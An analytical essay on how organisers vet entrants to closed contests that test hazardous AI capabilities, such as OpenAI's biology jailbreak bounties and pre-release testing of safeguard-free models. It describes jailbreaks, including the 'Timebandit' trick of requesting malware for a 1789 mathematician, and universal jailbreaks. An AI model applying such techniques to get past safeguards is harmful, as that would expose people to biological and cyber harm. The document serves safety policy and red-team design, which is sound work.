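# Vetting participants in closed contests that elicit hazardous AI capabilities

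## Closed contests and why entry to them is restricted

Companies that build large AI models test them for hazardous capabilities, which are abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon. Some also pay people outside the company to look for these capabilities. Ordinary bug bounties, in which software companies pay people who report flaws, are often open to anyone who signs up. In the bounties that the AI company OpenAI has run on biological hazards, and in the invited programme of its rival Anthropic, the organiser decides who may enter. A competition or bounty with this restriction is a closed contest. Its pool is the people or teams who take part, and vetting is any check of expertise, identity or intent used to decide who gets into the pool. An outsider is a capable person whom the organiser's usual channels and credentials would not bring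 in.

### Why a developer's own tests need an outside check

A model's answer to a plain question is a poor guide to the most it can do. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, lists the usual techniques. A tester can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, or give it tools such as a command line or internet access. The tester can also generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers commonly build a scaffold, a program around the model that leads it through a task in stages and has it revise its own work. Developers also use fine-tuning, further training aimed at the ability being tested.

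AISI cites research in which the gains from these elicitation techniques were comparable to those from five to twenty times as much training compute. If gains are that large, a team that puts little effort into elicitation may greatly underestimate what a model can do just before the company releases it.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets on a hazardous task in its developer's tests (D) and the score it would get with the best method anyone could devise (B). The size of the gap, B − D, is unknown because nobody can try every method to find B. A test can therefore show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no more. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that the field's current tests are not yet enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

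More testing by the same people helps, though probably less than one would hope. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and finds that current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. If that is right, a second team with different habits has a fair chance of finding something the first team missed, even if it is no better overall. A developer also has some incentive not to discover that its model is more dangerous than it thought, because the discovery brings delay and extra safeguards. If an outside pool scores P, well above D, this shows that the gap was at least P − D, whatever the developer believed.

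How thorough elicitation must be depends on whom the developer is worried about. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the hazardous field and the computing power they can afford. Elicitation skill is the ability to get models to perform well in any field, so a person can have it without expertise in a domain such as virology, and a virologist can lack it. Elicitation is adequate when no one in the stated threat group would be expected to get materially more from the model than the testers did.

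Some developers already promise something close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' written safety policies, quotes one in which the developer commits to extrapolating its elicitation effort to the resources of the relevant threat actors. The raters gave the policy 75% on this criterion, withholding full marks partly because the developer had not explained what resources it assumed those actors had. A contest is one way to check whether a developer's elicitation is as thorough as its policy promises.

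### Two kinds of contest

Contests around hazardous capabilities ask one of two questions, and the difference affects nearly everything about who should be let in.

One kind of closed contest tests whether a model's safeguards hold. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add further layers of protection. For GPT-5.6, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), those layers include classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still producing it. A jailbreak is a method for getting past these safeguards. heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* describes an old one called Timebandit, which confused ChatGPT about the year. A user could get malware by requesting it on behalf of a mathematician living in 1789 with access to modern tools. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works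 on a range of questions the safeguards should block, which makes it a far more serious failure than a trick that works once.

The other kind of contest tests how much the model can do without its safeguards. Entrants receive a version that does not refuse and compete to get the strongest performance out of it. Only this kind measures the elicitation gap directly. A jailbreak bounty goes to whoever gets a fixed set of questions answered, with no extra reward for drawing out better answers than the developer's own tests did. The two kinds are related, since a developer that overrates its safeguards has also failed to test its own model hard enough. But the strength of a model's safeguards does not show how capable the model is without them.

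The second kind, the capability contest, exposes entrants to much more hazard. In a jailbreak contest, most attempts end in a refusal, and hazardous text appears only when an attack works, mainly in answer to questions the organiser chose in advance. In a capability contest, it may appear from the first prompt, on whatever subject the entrant picks, and the best entrant leaves with a tested way of getting the most out of the model. Organisers very likely vet entrants more strictly for this kind of contest. Developers' practice outside contests supports this inference. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 to the public but reserves its most sensitive biological capabilities for people it trusts. In May 2026, it widened access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, but only for vetted developers and US government partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

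The best documented closed contests are of the first kind. The nearest well-documented cases to the second kind are commissioned assessments, which have no prize and no rival entrants. The fullest account is SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, an independent biosecurity evaluator, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before its release. The versions it tested included a "railfree" one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's full ability, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

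The results show the risk of giving anyone such a model. With the classifiers switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a test of difficult virology questions on which the expert baseline is 21.6%. The railfree version scored 69.8% on a test of whether an AI agent can evade the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio saw no distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models. Its most consequential finding was that an early version with the classifiers off refused only 2.1% of requests on the screening-evasion test, where previous pre-release models had refused every one. SecureBio reported this within days, before launch, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. The fault was in one layer of the safeguards, and the complete production version blocked these requests throughout.

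Testers can also reduce the hazard by changing the task. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that a group called Sequitur Research measured how much of a laboratory workflow the same model could carry out on its own, using a simulated laboratory and three harmless stand-in organisms. Entrants in a contest designed this way would learn less that is dangerous, but applying the results to harmful organisms would require a further inference.

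### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI launched its biology bounty on July 17, 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. It offered $25,000 to the first entrant to find one universal jailbreaking prompt that would get answers to ten questions on biological and chemical safety, starting from a clean chat (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success.

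OpenAI invited people from what it called "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" (people who attack a system to test it). Everyone else could apply, and OpenAI was looking for experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants gave their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. They needed an existing ChatGPT account, and those accepted had to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Some researchers object to the breadth of the NDA.

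OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms in September and added a requirement that the winning prompt work without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from April 23 to June 22, halved the number of questions and removed the $10,000 prize. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications and doubled the top reward.

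| Opened | Model | Questions | Top prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10 | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 10 | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5, only in the Codex desktop app | 5 | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 onward, with GPT-5.5 until July 27 | number not announced | $50,000 |

The questions are not public, so their number alone does not establish a trend in difficulty. Five hard questions may well be a tougher target than ten easy ones. The entry terms have hardly changed. The July 2026 form requires name, affiliation and experience, and applicants still need an existing ChatGPT account and must still sign an NDA. The published requirements no longer include the 150-word plan, which was the only item on the 2025 form about what applicants would try rather than who they were.

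OpenAI has not publicly announced any change to the programme since July, though it has released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The programme was to cover frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward, and OpenAI said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope. The newer models may therefore already be in scope without the public knowing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that in November the company raised the top payout in its separate bug bounty, for an exceptional critical finding, to more than three times the biology prize.

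The bounty is a small part of the work on these safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used expert human testers and outside testers, and ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that took over 700,000 GPU hours. The bounty can add people who think of attacks that the staff, contractors and automated search would not have tried, but whether it does depends on who is admitted.

### Four degrees of openness

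Bounty platforms have standard terms for how restricted a programme is. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) describes four types of programme at Intigriti, a company that runs bounties for clients. A public programme advertises all its details, and any researcher who registers can submit a report. A registered programme is visible only to researchers already on the platform, and the client can limit it to those who have passed an identity check. An application programme shows limited information to everyone and discloses the rest to accepted applicants. An invitation-only programme is visible only to researchers the client invites, based on their known skills and other attributes.

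OpenAI's biology bounty combines the last two. The company calls it private and invites people from its own list, but it also publishes the prize and rules and accepts applications. Its other programmes show that the restriction depends on the subject. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack a user's AI agent. It excluded jailbreaks from that programme and directed researchers interested in biological risk to its private campaigns.

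Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which Parsons quotes, says that open programmes bring more diverse submissions, while invitation-only ones make risk easier to manage. It also suggests a hybrid in which anyone can take part and trusted testers get extra access. Parsons adds that people skilled at attacking AI safeguards are scarce, so a private programme may be enough to reach them. But Parsons also argues that many researchers learn their skills in public programmes, so a field with only private ones would produce new talent more slowly. Parsons doesn't recommend one type of programme over the others, perhaps because Intigriti sells all four.

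### The case for restriction

OpenAI's announcements say who may enter and leave the reasons mostly to the reader. "Easier to manage risks" is not yet an argument. Spelled out, the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Entrants may see hazardous output.
2. Entrants may learn methods that work elsewhere, on other models or on later versions of the same one.
3. Some entrants may misuse what they have seen or learned, or leak it to someone who will.
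4. Turning people away makes this less likely than letting them in.

The first premise is true of a capability contest almost by definition. In a jailbreak bounty, it is true of participants who succeed and, to a lesser degree, of those who partly succeed.

There is decent evidence for the second. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, a precaution that makes sense only if old attacks sometimes work on new models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which otherwise encourages developers to cooperate on testing, warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Leaking a method may be worse than leaking an answer, because a universal jailbreak helps with every question until someone fixes it.

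The third premise requires only a few malicious or careless people, and such people almost certainly use AI models. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make bioweapons or poisons, with most asking about poisons. It is unclear how many could have acted on the answers, and Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still the greater danger. An honest entrant with a badly secured laptop could also cause a leak.

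The fourth premise is the easiest to take for granted, and its strength depends on the kind of contest. Anyone OpenAI rejects from its biology bounty can still open ChatGPT and attack the model on their own, as the users in Pearl's account did when there was no contest to enter. Rejection withholds the test questions, the chance of the prize and, presumably, permission to try, so it provides only modest protection. It provides much more when the contest uses a model like the railfree GPT-6.2 Astra, because the public cannot get that version anywhere and admitting an entrant gives them access to the hazard itself.

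## Screening for expertise

When choosing entrants, OpenAI and Anthropic both look for experience, which can mean either domain expertise or elicitation skill. A virologist knows which steps of a procedure tend to fail and can recognize a sound answer about them. Someone skilled at elicitation knows when to break up a task and when to abandon an unproductive conversation.

Some evidence suggests that working well with AI is a separate ability from general cleverness. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without an AI model, and could distinguish each person's ability alone from their ability with AI. People who were better at inferring what others know (theory of mind) did better with AI but no better alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports, for the same study, that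 treating the two abilities as distinct improved the statistical model's predictions by about five standard errors. Even so, the best solo problem-solvers also did best overall. The participants were also not trying to get a model to do something hazardous, so the result applies only loosely to contests where people are.

### What an application form can detect

Of the items on OpenAI's 2025 form, affiliation is mainly a sign of domain expertise. Universities and companies employ people as virologists, but someone who is very good at prompting models may have an unrelated job or none. A track record can reveal either kind of skill, but only if the applicant has used it somewhere that left evidence. OpenAI's nondisclosure agreement covers all findings, so an entrant who beats its safeguards may be unable to tell the next organiser.

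An applicant to OpenAI's bounty can qualify with experience in either elicitation or biology. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited applications from experienced red teamers and people with demonstrated expertise in finding jailbreaks. These criteria screen for elicitation skill and don't mention biology. Requirements also varied across the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from no stated expertise to a professional licence.

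### RAND's black cell

An early study by RAND, an American research organisation, shows how badly credentials can predict results. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had 15 teams of three play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Each team, or "cell", had seven weeks and at most 80 hours of work per member. In each of four scenarios, one "red" cell had only the internet, and two others had the internet plus one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023.

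Besides these 12 cells, RAND had three others, all of which worked on the third scenario. Two "crimson" cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Members of the "black" cell were highly experienced with language models, including jailbreaking, but lacked biological and operational experience. RAND added the black cell partway through, after seeing red cells struggle to get useful help from the models.

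Experts rated each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), once for biological feasibility and once for operational feasibility. The overall score was the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product, which penalises a plan that is strong on one side and hopeless on the other. Across the 12 red cells, those with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than those without, a difference well within chance (p = 0.64). The differences between kinds of team were much larger. These are the scores for the third scenario:

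| Cell | Access | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Internet only | 3.57 |
| Red | Internet and model A | 2.37 |
| Red | Internet and model B | 3.24 |
| Crimson | Internet and model A | 2.12 |
| Crimson | Internet and model B | 1.25 |
| Black | Internet and model B | 5.24 |

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that the black cell scored almost double the corresponding red teams. That figure compares the black cell with the average score of 2.81 for the two red cells that had a model. The black cell scored about 1.6 times as high as the red cell with the same model.

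Mouton and colleagues went through the chat logs, spoke to the cell's members and concluded that the cell did not owe its score to getting more out of the model through skilled jailbreaking. They credit the biological half of the plan to diligent reading and good interpretation of the academic literature on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. (Walsh mistakenly describes this literature as being about the models.) The cell did not rely on the model or on jailbreaks for its central tactics either. Its score is therefore poor evidence for the value of elicitation skill, and better evidence that able people can pick up a good deal of domain knowledge in a few weeks.

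The score is also a little high. The black cell finished late, so only four experts rated its plan instead of eight, and they skipped the formal discussion. The other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average after that discussion. With half a point off, the black cell would still lead its scenario comfortably, but it would no longer have the best plan of all 15, because a red cell scored 5.11 in the second scenario, which was biologically the easiest.

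An organiser who admitted only people with biological credentials would have turned away the black cell, whose three members produced the best plan in their scenario. This one case shows that such a rule can exclude a strong team, but not how often it would. The crimson cells had no biologists either, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The black cell may have done well simply because its members were unusually hard-working, and nobody can tell without a second black cell.

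### A hacking competition with an AI assistant

A more recent study has more participants and measures something closer to elicitation. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour hacking contest at a university. Each of the 17 challenges hid a piece of text, the "flag", which participants submitted to prove they had solved it. Participants had a chat assistant that ran on Claude models, the strongest of which was Sonnet 4.5.

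The highest scorers reported both security knowledge and AI expertise. Among participants with low security expertise but high AI expertise, 64% reached intermediate to high scores and 91% solved several challenges. Of those with neither, 85% solved one challenge or none. Only three participants had security knowledge but little AI expertise, and two of them solved one challenge or none.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Tang and colleagues do not state the sizes of the first two groups. The 64% and 91% fit 7 and 10 people out of 11, and the 85% fits 11 out of 13 or 17 out of 20. Even the smaller combination totals 24 people, but the study's table lists only 22 with low security expertise. Participants also self-reported all their expertise. The study measured AI expertise by the number of *security* challenges a person had solved with AI, so anyone rated highly expert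 had already solved more than five problems of the kind in the contest. Some of the apparent elicitation skill is therefore probably security experience.

The chat logs help explain the scores. Participants with more AI expertise used recognised prompting techniques about 66% of the time and succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear. Those with less expertise used the techniques 23% of the time and succeeded in 27% of such tasks. AI novices also accounted for 91% of the cases in which the model's safeguards blocked a request. Security knowledge also helped, according to a challenge author who reviewed six of the logs. Participants who had it gave the model hypotheses and observations, while those without it tended to get stuck following the model's unproductive approach on the harder challenges.

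Experience in past contests was a poor predictor of who would do well. Eight of the top ten scorers had attended two or fewer earlier competitions, and four of those eight had attended none. Requiring an extensive contest record would have excluded most of the top scorers. But 36 of the 41 participants had attended four or fewer, so people with little experience would have filled much of the top ten even if experience made no difference. A thin record is therefore a bad reason to reject someone, but these results don't show that beginners do better.

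Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges with no human help. The best agent scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then reran it on the five challenges it had failed, with a person watching and occasionally stepping in. The agent solved two more, raising its score to 5,700, which would have won. In one of the two, a person with reverse engineering experience saw that the agent was wasting its budget trying to run a program that could not run in its environment, and told it to read the code instead. The developers knew which challenges to revisit, so the gain may overstate the value of human help. Still, it suggests that when the organiser can run its own agents, a human entrant can contribute a few good interventions where the agents are stuck.

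Many people working with a model do worse than the model does alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people with little biological training several leading models and plenty of time. On a molecular biology test, these novices scored 25%, while models answering alone scored 49%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical life-science questions, the novices scored 42% and the models 61%. The novices did outscore human experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline, but this is little help in deciding whom to admit, because the experts had no AI model and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. An organiser would like to know how much experts get from a model compared with novices using the same one, but the study had no group of experts using a model.

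### What domain experts are needed for

The best reason to want domain experts is that they can tell a correct hazardous answer from a plausible wrong one. This matters because a jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then attacked them with eight jailbreaks. On mathematics, every jailbreak got past the refusals, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. An entrant who cannot judge the output might report success and submit wrong answers.

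Novices seem bad at judging whether an answer is right. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, suggests, as one of several possible explanations for its results, that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know what to ask next. When the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time. In RAND's exercise, too, the red cell with model A in the third scenario got its biology wrong, built the rest of its plan on the mistake and received the lowest biological score of all 15.

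Entrants need enough expertise to judge their own attempts, even if the organiser fixes the questions and has experts mark the final answers. Elicitation is a search, and an entrant who cannot tell whether the fifth attempt was better than the fourth has no way to improve. In the hacking contest, entrants could tell at once whether an attempt had worked by whether it produced the flag. Biology has no equivalent check, so the hacking contest success of people with AI expertise and little security knowledge probably overstates how well their counterparts would do in a biology contest.

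An organiser could give entrants the feedback they lack by scoring every attempt as it comes in. If the questions are hazardous, though, non-experts would learn from the scores which of their dangerous answers are right, which they could not have worked out alone. Domain experts would learn less from the same scores.

The experts' advantage is also shrinking. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 test of virology troubleshooting in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, but a virologist who would have got the question wrong is not an ideal judge of the answer. Zhang and colleagues also write that even experts can no longer reliably evaluate what models produce. If they are right, an organiser needs specialists in the exact subject of each question, and requiring only "experience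 in biology" would not secure them.

### Does it follow that only experts should enter?

The simple argument for screening is that a contest should admit only experts because they find more. This argument combines several claims, some stronger than others.

The claim that experts find more is well supported for people with both domain expertise and elicitation skill, who came top in the hacking contest. The evidence is thin for people with only one of these. The case for domain experts without elicitation skill rests on their judgement of answers, and the three such people in the hacking contest mostly did badly. The case for elicitation skill alone rests on perhaps 11 people, who had some relevant practice.

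The argument also depends on organisers being able to recognise experts. Asking applicants for their affiliation and track record will identify people who are already known, most of whom will be good, but it is much worse at identifying experts who aren't. The black cell would have looked weak on a form about biology and strong on one about jailbreaking. Neither form would have captured how its members read, which RAND thinks made the difference.

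Even if organisers could recognise experts perfectly, they should not necessarily admit only experts, because a contest's value lies in its best entry, not its average one. If ten experts each had an independent 10% chance of finding something the developer missed, the contest would succeed about 65% of the time. Adding 30 people who each had an independent 2% chance would raise that to about 81%, although the average entrant would be much worse. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence favours the experts in particular, since people with the same training are likely to try the same things. People from distant fields sometimes solve problems that specialists cannot.

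The main drawback of admitting more people to a jailbreak contest is the staff time it takes. Anthropic said that it kept its programme invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. That is a good reason to limit numbers, but an organiser still has to decide which people to choose. In a capability contest every entrant gets access to the hazard, so a small pool makes sense. Even then, the ten strongest applicants may not make the strongest group of ten. A tenth virologist from a similar laboratory will mostly repeat the work of the other nine, and a mediocre biologist who is excellent at using AI models might add more.

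Expertise does not make an entrant safer. A malicious virologist could do far more harm with a hazardous answer than a novice could. Screening for expertise mainly saves the organiser time and keeps up the quality of the entries, so an organiser worried about misuse needs a separate check.

### Mixed teams and qualifying tasks

One remedy is to look for both skills in a team instead of in each person. A domain expert can judge the answers while a partner works on the model, and neither needs the other's credentials. This resembles the arrangement that earned the extra points in the hacking study. But putting one person of each kind on a team does not guarantee that they will use each other's skills well. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each of RAND's red cells include a strategist, someone with biological experience and someone with experience of language models, yet the 12 cells averaged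 only about 3.4 out of 9. The models of 2023 were weak and often refused to help, which may explain most of this result.

A better remedy, at least for finding people without credentials, is a harmless qualifying task that tests the skill the contest needs. Nikolić and colleagues have more or less designed one for jailbreak contests. The organiser trains a model to refuse questions on some innocent subject, applicants try to make it answer, and a program marks the answers against a key. Applicants pass only if they get past the refusals and the answers are still accurate. Since nothing in the test is dangerous, anyone can attempt it, and the organiser need only examine the identity and intent of those who pass.

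For a capability contest, the test could be a hard but harmless laboratory-planning problem that the organiser has already tried its best to solve with the same model. Testing applicants with and without AI, as Riedl and Weidmann did, would separate what they know from what they can get out of the model. The organiser should also score the model working alone, because the useful applicants are those who beat that score. Agents already beat most human teams in the hacking contest, so an applicant could pass an easy test just by running one.

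Such tests have their own weaknesses. AISI found that elicitation methods transfer poorly between tasks, so someone who excels on harmless chemistry may be ordinary on virology. The wording of the test could also matter. In simulations with AI attackers, Feffer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions contained examples and less often when they defined the harm. Applicants would at least need identical instructions, and an organiser might want to try more than one version before trusting the ranking. A long unpaid test will also put off people with little free time, including some of the specialists the contest wants.

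A single test admits people who are good at that test. An organiser could keep a few places for applicants who fail it, or have no record, but propose something unusual. To identify them, it could ask for the 150-word plan that OpenAI has dropped from its published requirements. The plan would take applicants perhaps an hour to write, and reviewers could read it before they looked at the name and affiliation.

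## Checking identity and judging intent

To guard against misuse, an organiser needs to know who the applicant is, whether anything in their record disqualifies them, and how they intend to use what they learn. Organisers can usually establish identity, but they can only partly check a record and can hardly judge intent.

Organizers can check identity using documents. According to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*, researchers on that bounty platform upload an identity document and a well-lit photo of their face, and a contractor checks them. Someone can still pass with a good forgery or a borrowed name, but it takes some effort.

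An applicant's record takes more work to check than their identity and is less informative. It contains only what somebody noticed and wrote down, perhaps in another country, and a private company cannot see much of what governments hold. Nobody can look up an applicant's intent. Applicants who plan to do harm will profess the same interest in safety as everyone else, and those who are honest now may not be in a year.

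OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for a name and an affiliation, which are claims about identity. Applicants must also already have a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI could learn more about them from their past conversations. But a virologist's ordinary questions may look alarming, and a careful attacker would have asked alarming questions from a different account.

### The Select Agent Program

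Biology already has a system for deciding who may handle dangerous material. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health or agriculture. Anyone who wants access to them must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* defines access to include being able to get hold of an agent, as well as working with one. Someone whose duties will never let them reach an agent can skip the assessment but should have an approved escort.

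The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* describes the assessment as an "electronic records check". Applicants send a form and their fingerprints. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists what analysts then search: criminal, immigration and court records, the no-fly list, records of refused firearm purchases, mental health records from the military and the Department of Veterans Affairs, Canadian police data and the FBI's classified databases. The FBI passes its findings to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, which grants or denies access.

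The law bars people for quite different reasons:

- a conviction or pending indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or being a fugitive
- unlawful drug use, which for the FBI includes using cannabis in the past year even where state law allows it
- a committal to a mental institution, or a formal ruling of mental incapacity
- a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
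- being in the country illegally
- being a national of a country that the US has designated as a supporter of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident
- membership of a terrorist organisation, or working for one or for the government of a designated country
- reasonable suspicion, by a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency, of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation or of being a foreign agent.

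Only the last two come close to testing intent, and the last applies only if an agency already suspects the person. The rest are proxies. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page gives the aim as keeping these agents from people who "might intend to misuse them", which is much more than a records search can achieve. But the proxies are clear. An analyst can establish whether someone is under indictment without guessing at their character, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which inspected the assessments, found that they provide a clear standard for access.

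By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and restricted 500 people, or about one for every 177 assessments. The assessment total probably includes renewals, in which case the proportion of people restricted is somewhat higher. The rate could be low because nearly all applicants are safe, because dangerous people don't apply, or because they apply and pass. The 500 also include an unknown number of people restricted for something like a cannabis offence.

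The assessment cannot detect a person with no record whom nobody suspects, or one who forms a plan after passing. The FBI partly addresses the second problem by continuously monitoring about 10,700 people and receiving an alert when one of them is arrested. It also enrols all foreign-born applicants in an alert service run by the Department of Homeland Security. An arrest is late evidence, but it allows the programme to withdraw access.

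A contest organiser who copied this system would have a weaker one. A private company can buy a criminal background check, but it cannot search classified databases. The FBI also requires applicants to be physically in the United States, whereas a contest may want people from anywhere. The most important difference is that an organiser who has approved the wrong person cannot take back a universal jailbreak that person has learned, whereas a laboratory can stop a scientist from opening the freezer. Monitoring entrants afterwards is therefore less useful than monitoring laboratory staff, and the initial decision to admit them matters more.

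### The anthrax letters

The authorised insider is the hard case for any such system. In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores in the United States. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports that 22 people developed anthrax between October 4 and November 20, and five of them died.

In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed what they described as the largest investigation into a bioweapons attack in US history. They concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2010) quotes their summary, which traces the anthrax to a single batch of spores that Ivins had created and maintained. Ivins had died before the investigation closed, so the case never went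 to trial.

If the FBI was right, the attacker had everything an organiser looks for in an applicant: expertise, an institutional affiliation and a legitimate reason to work with the material. The present checks began in 2003 under a law passed after the attacks, according to slides by the FBI (2009), so the letters do not show that those checks failed. But it is hard to see which of the legal bars would stop a respected scientist with a clean record who decides to post such letters.

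The scientific part of the FBI's case later came into doubt. A committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed it and found that the science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax came from. UPI's *Report examines FBI anthrax investigation* (2011) says the genetic analysis "did not definitively demonstrate" that the spores came from Ivins's laboratory. The committee's task was to examine the science, and it did not find that Ivins was innocent. The FBI also relied on ordinary detective work, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include a chart of the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night. An insider attack remains the official explanation and a plausible one, but the evidence is not strong enough to cite the case as proof that vetted insiders attack.

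The investigation is useful here even if its conclusion was wrong. By the FBI's account, investigators did not settle on the source of the spores until 2007. The Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) also has a section on eliminating an earlier suspect, the scientist Steven Hatfill. These investigators had search warrants, a new branch of forensic science and a crime that had already happened. An organiser judging intent from an application form, before anyone has done anything, is unlikely to do better.

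### How many honest people a screen excludes

A screen for intent might still be useful if it were right most of the time, but how useful would depend heavily on how rare malicious applicants are.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a contest and two of them are malicious. The organiser's screen catches 80% of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two malicious applicants and about 50 of the 998 honest ones. If the organiser rejects everyone flagged, it will turn away about 31 honest people for each malicious one.

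In general, let *b* be the proportion of applicants who are malicious (the base rate), *s* the proportion of malicious applicants the screen catches, and *f* the proportion of honest applicants it wrongly flags. The proportion of flagged people who are malicious is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here that is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0499), or about 3%. When *b* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *s*. Even a screen that caught both malicious applicants could flag only about 0.2% of honest applicants if half of its flags were to be correct.

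These numbers are invented, but the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) did a similar calculation for a real screening method. The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, taking a polygraph test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Council considered this more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. An examiner can make the test sensitive, so that it flags most spies, or strict, so that it rarely flags loyal employees.

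| Screen | People screened | Malicious | Malicious people caught | Honest people flagged | Flagged people who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest example | 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 50 | 3% |
| Polygraph, sensitive | 10,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Polygraph, strict | 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The polygraph's sensitive setting catches the same 80% as the screen in the contest example but flags 16% of honest people instead of 5%, so the contest example gives the organiser a more accurate screen than the polygraph. The strict setting lets eight of the ten spies through, even though it classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly.

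The Council's explanation of why polygraph screening is much harder than investigating a crime also applies to vetting contest participants, though nobody seems to be proposing polygraphs for them. An examiner investigating a crime can ask about a definite event, but screening questions have to be vague, and the examiner and examinee may not agree on what would count as a truthful answer. Screening before someone is hired is harder still, because the examiner has to predict future behaviour from past behaviour of a different kind. The Council's example is whether past drug use, or lying about it, predicts spying. A contest organiser faces the same problem in judging whether an applicant will one day misuse a jailbreak. In 2003 the Council found that no alternative, including background investigations, questionnaires and judging people's demeanour, had been shown to outperform the polygraph.

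A screen can still be useful. In the contest example, the proportion of malicious people falls from 0.2% of all applicants to about 0.04% of those who pass. Whether that is worth rejecting 50 honest applicants depends on the contest. When entrants get a model with its safeguards removed, turning away 31 honest people for each would-be poisoner stopped may be justified. Screening achieves much less in a jailbreak bounty, where the people rejected can still use the model.

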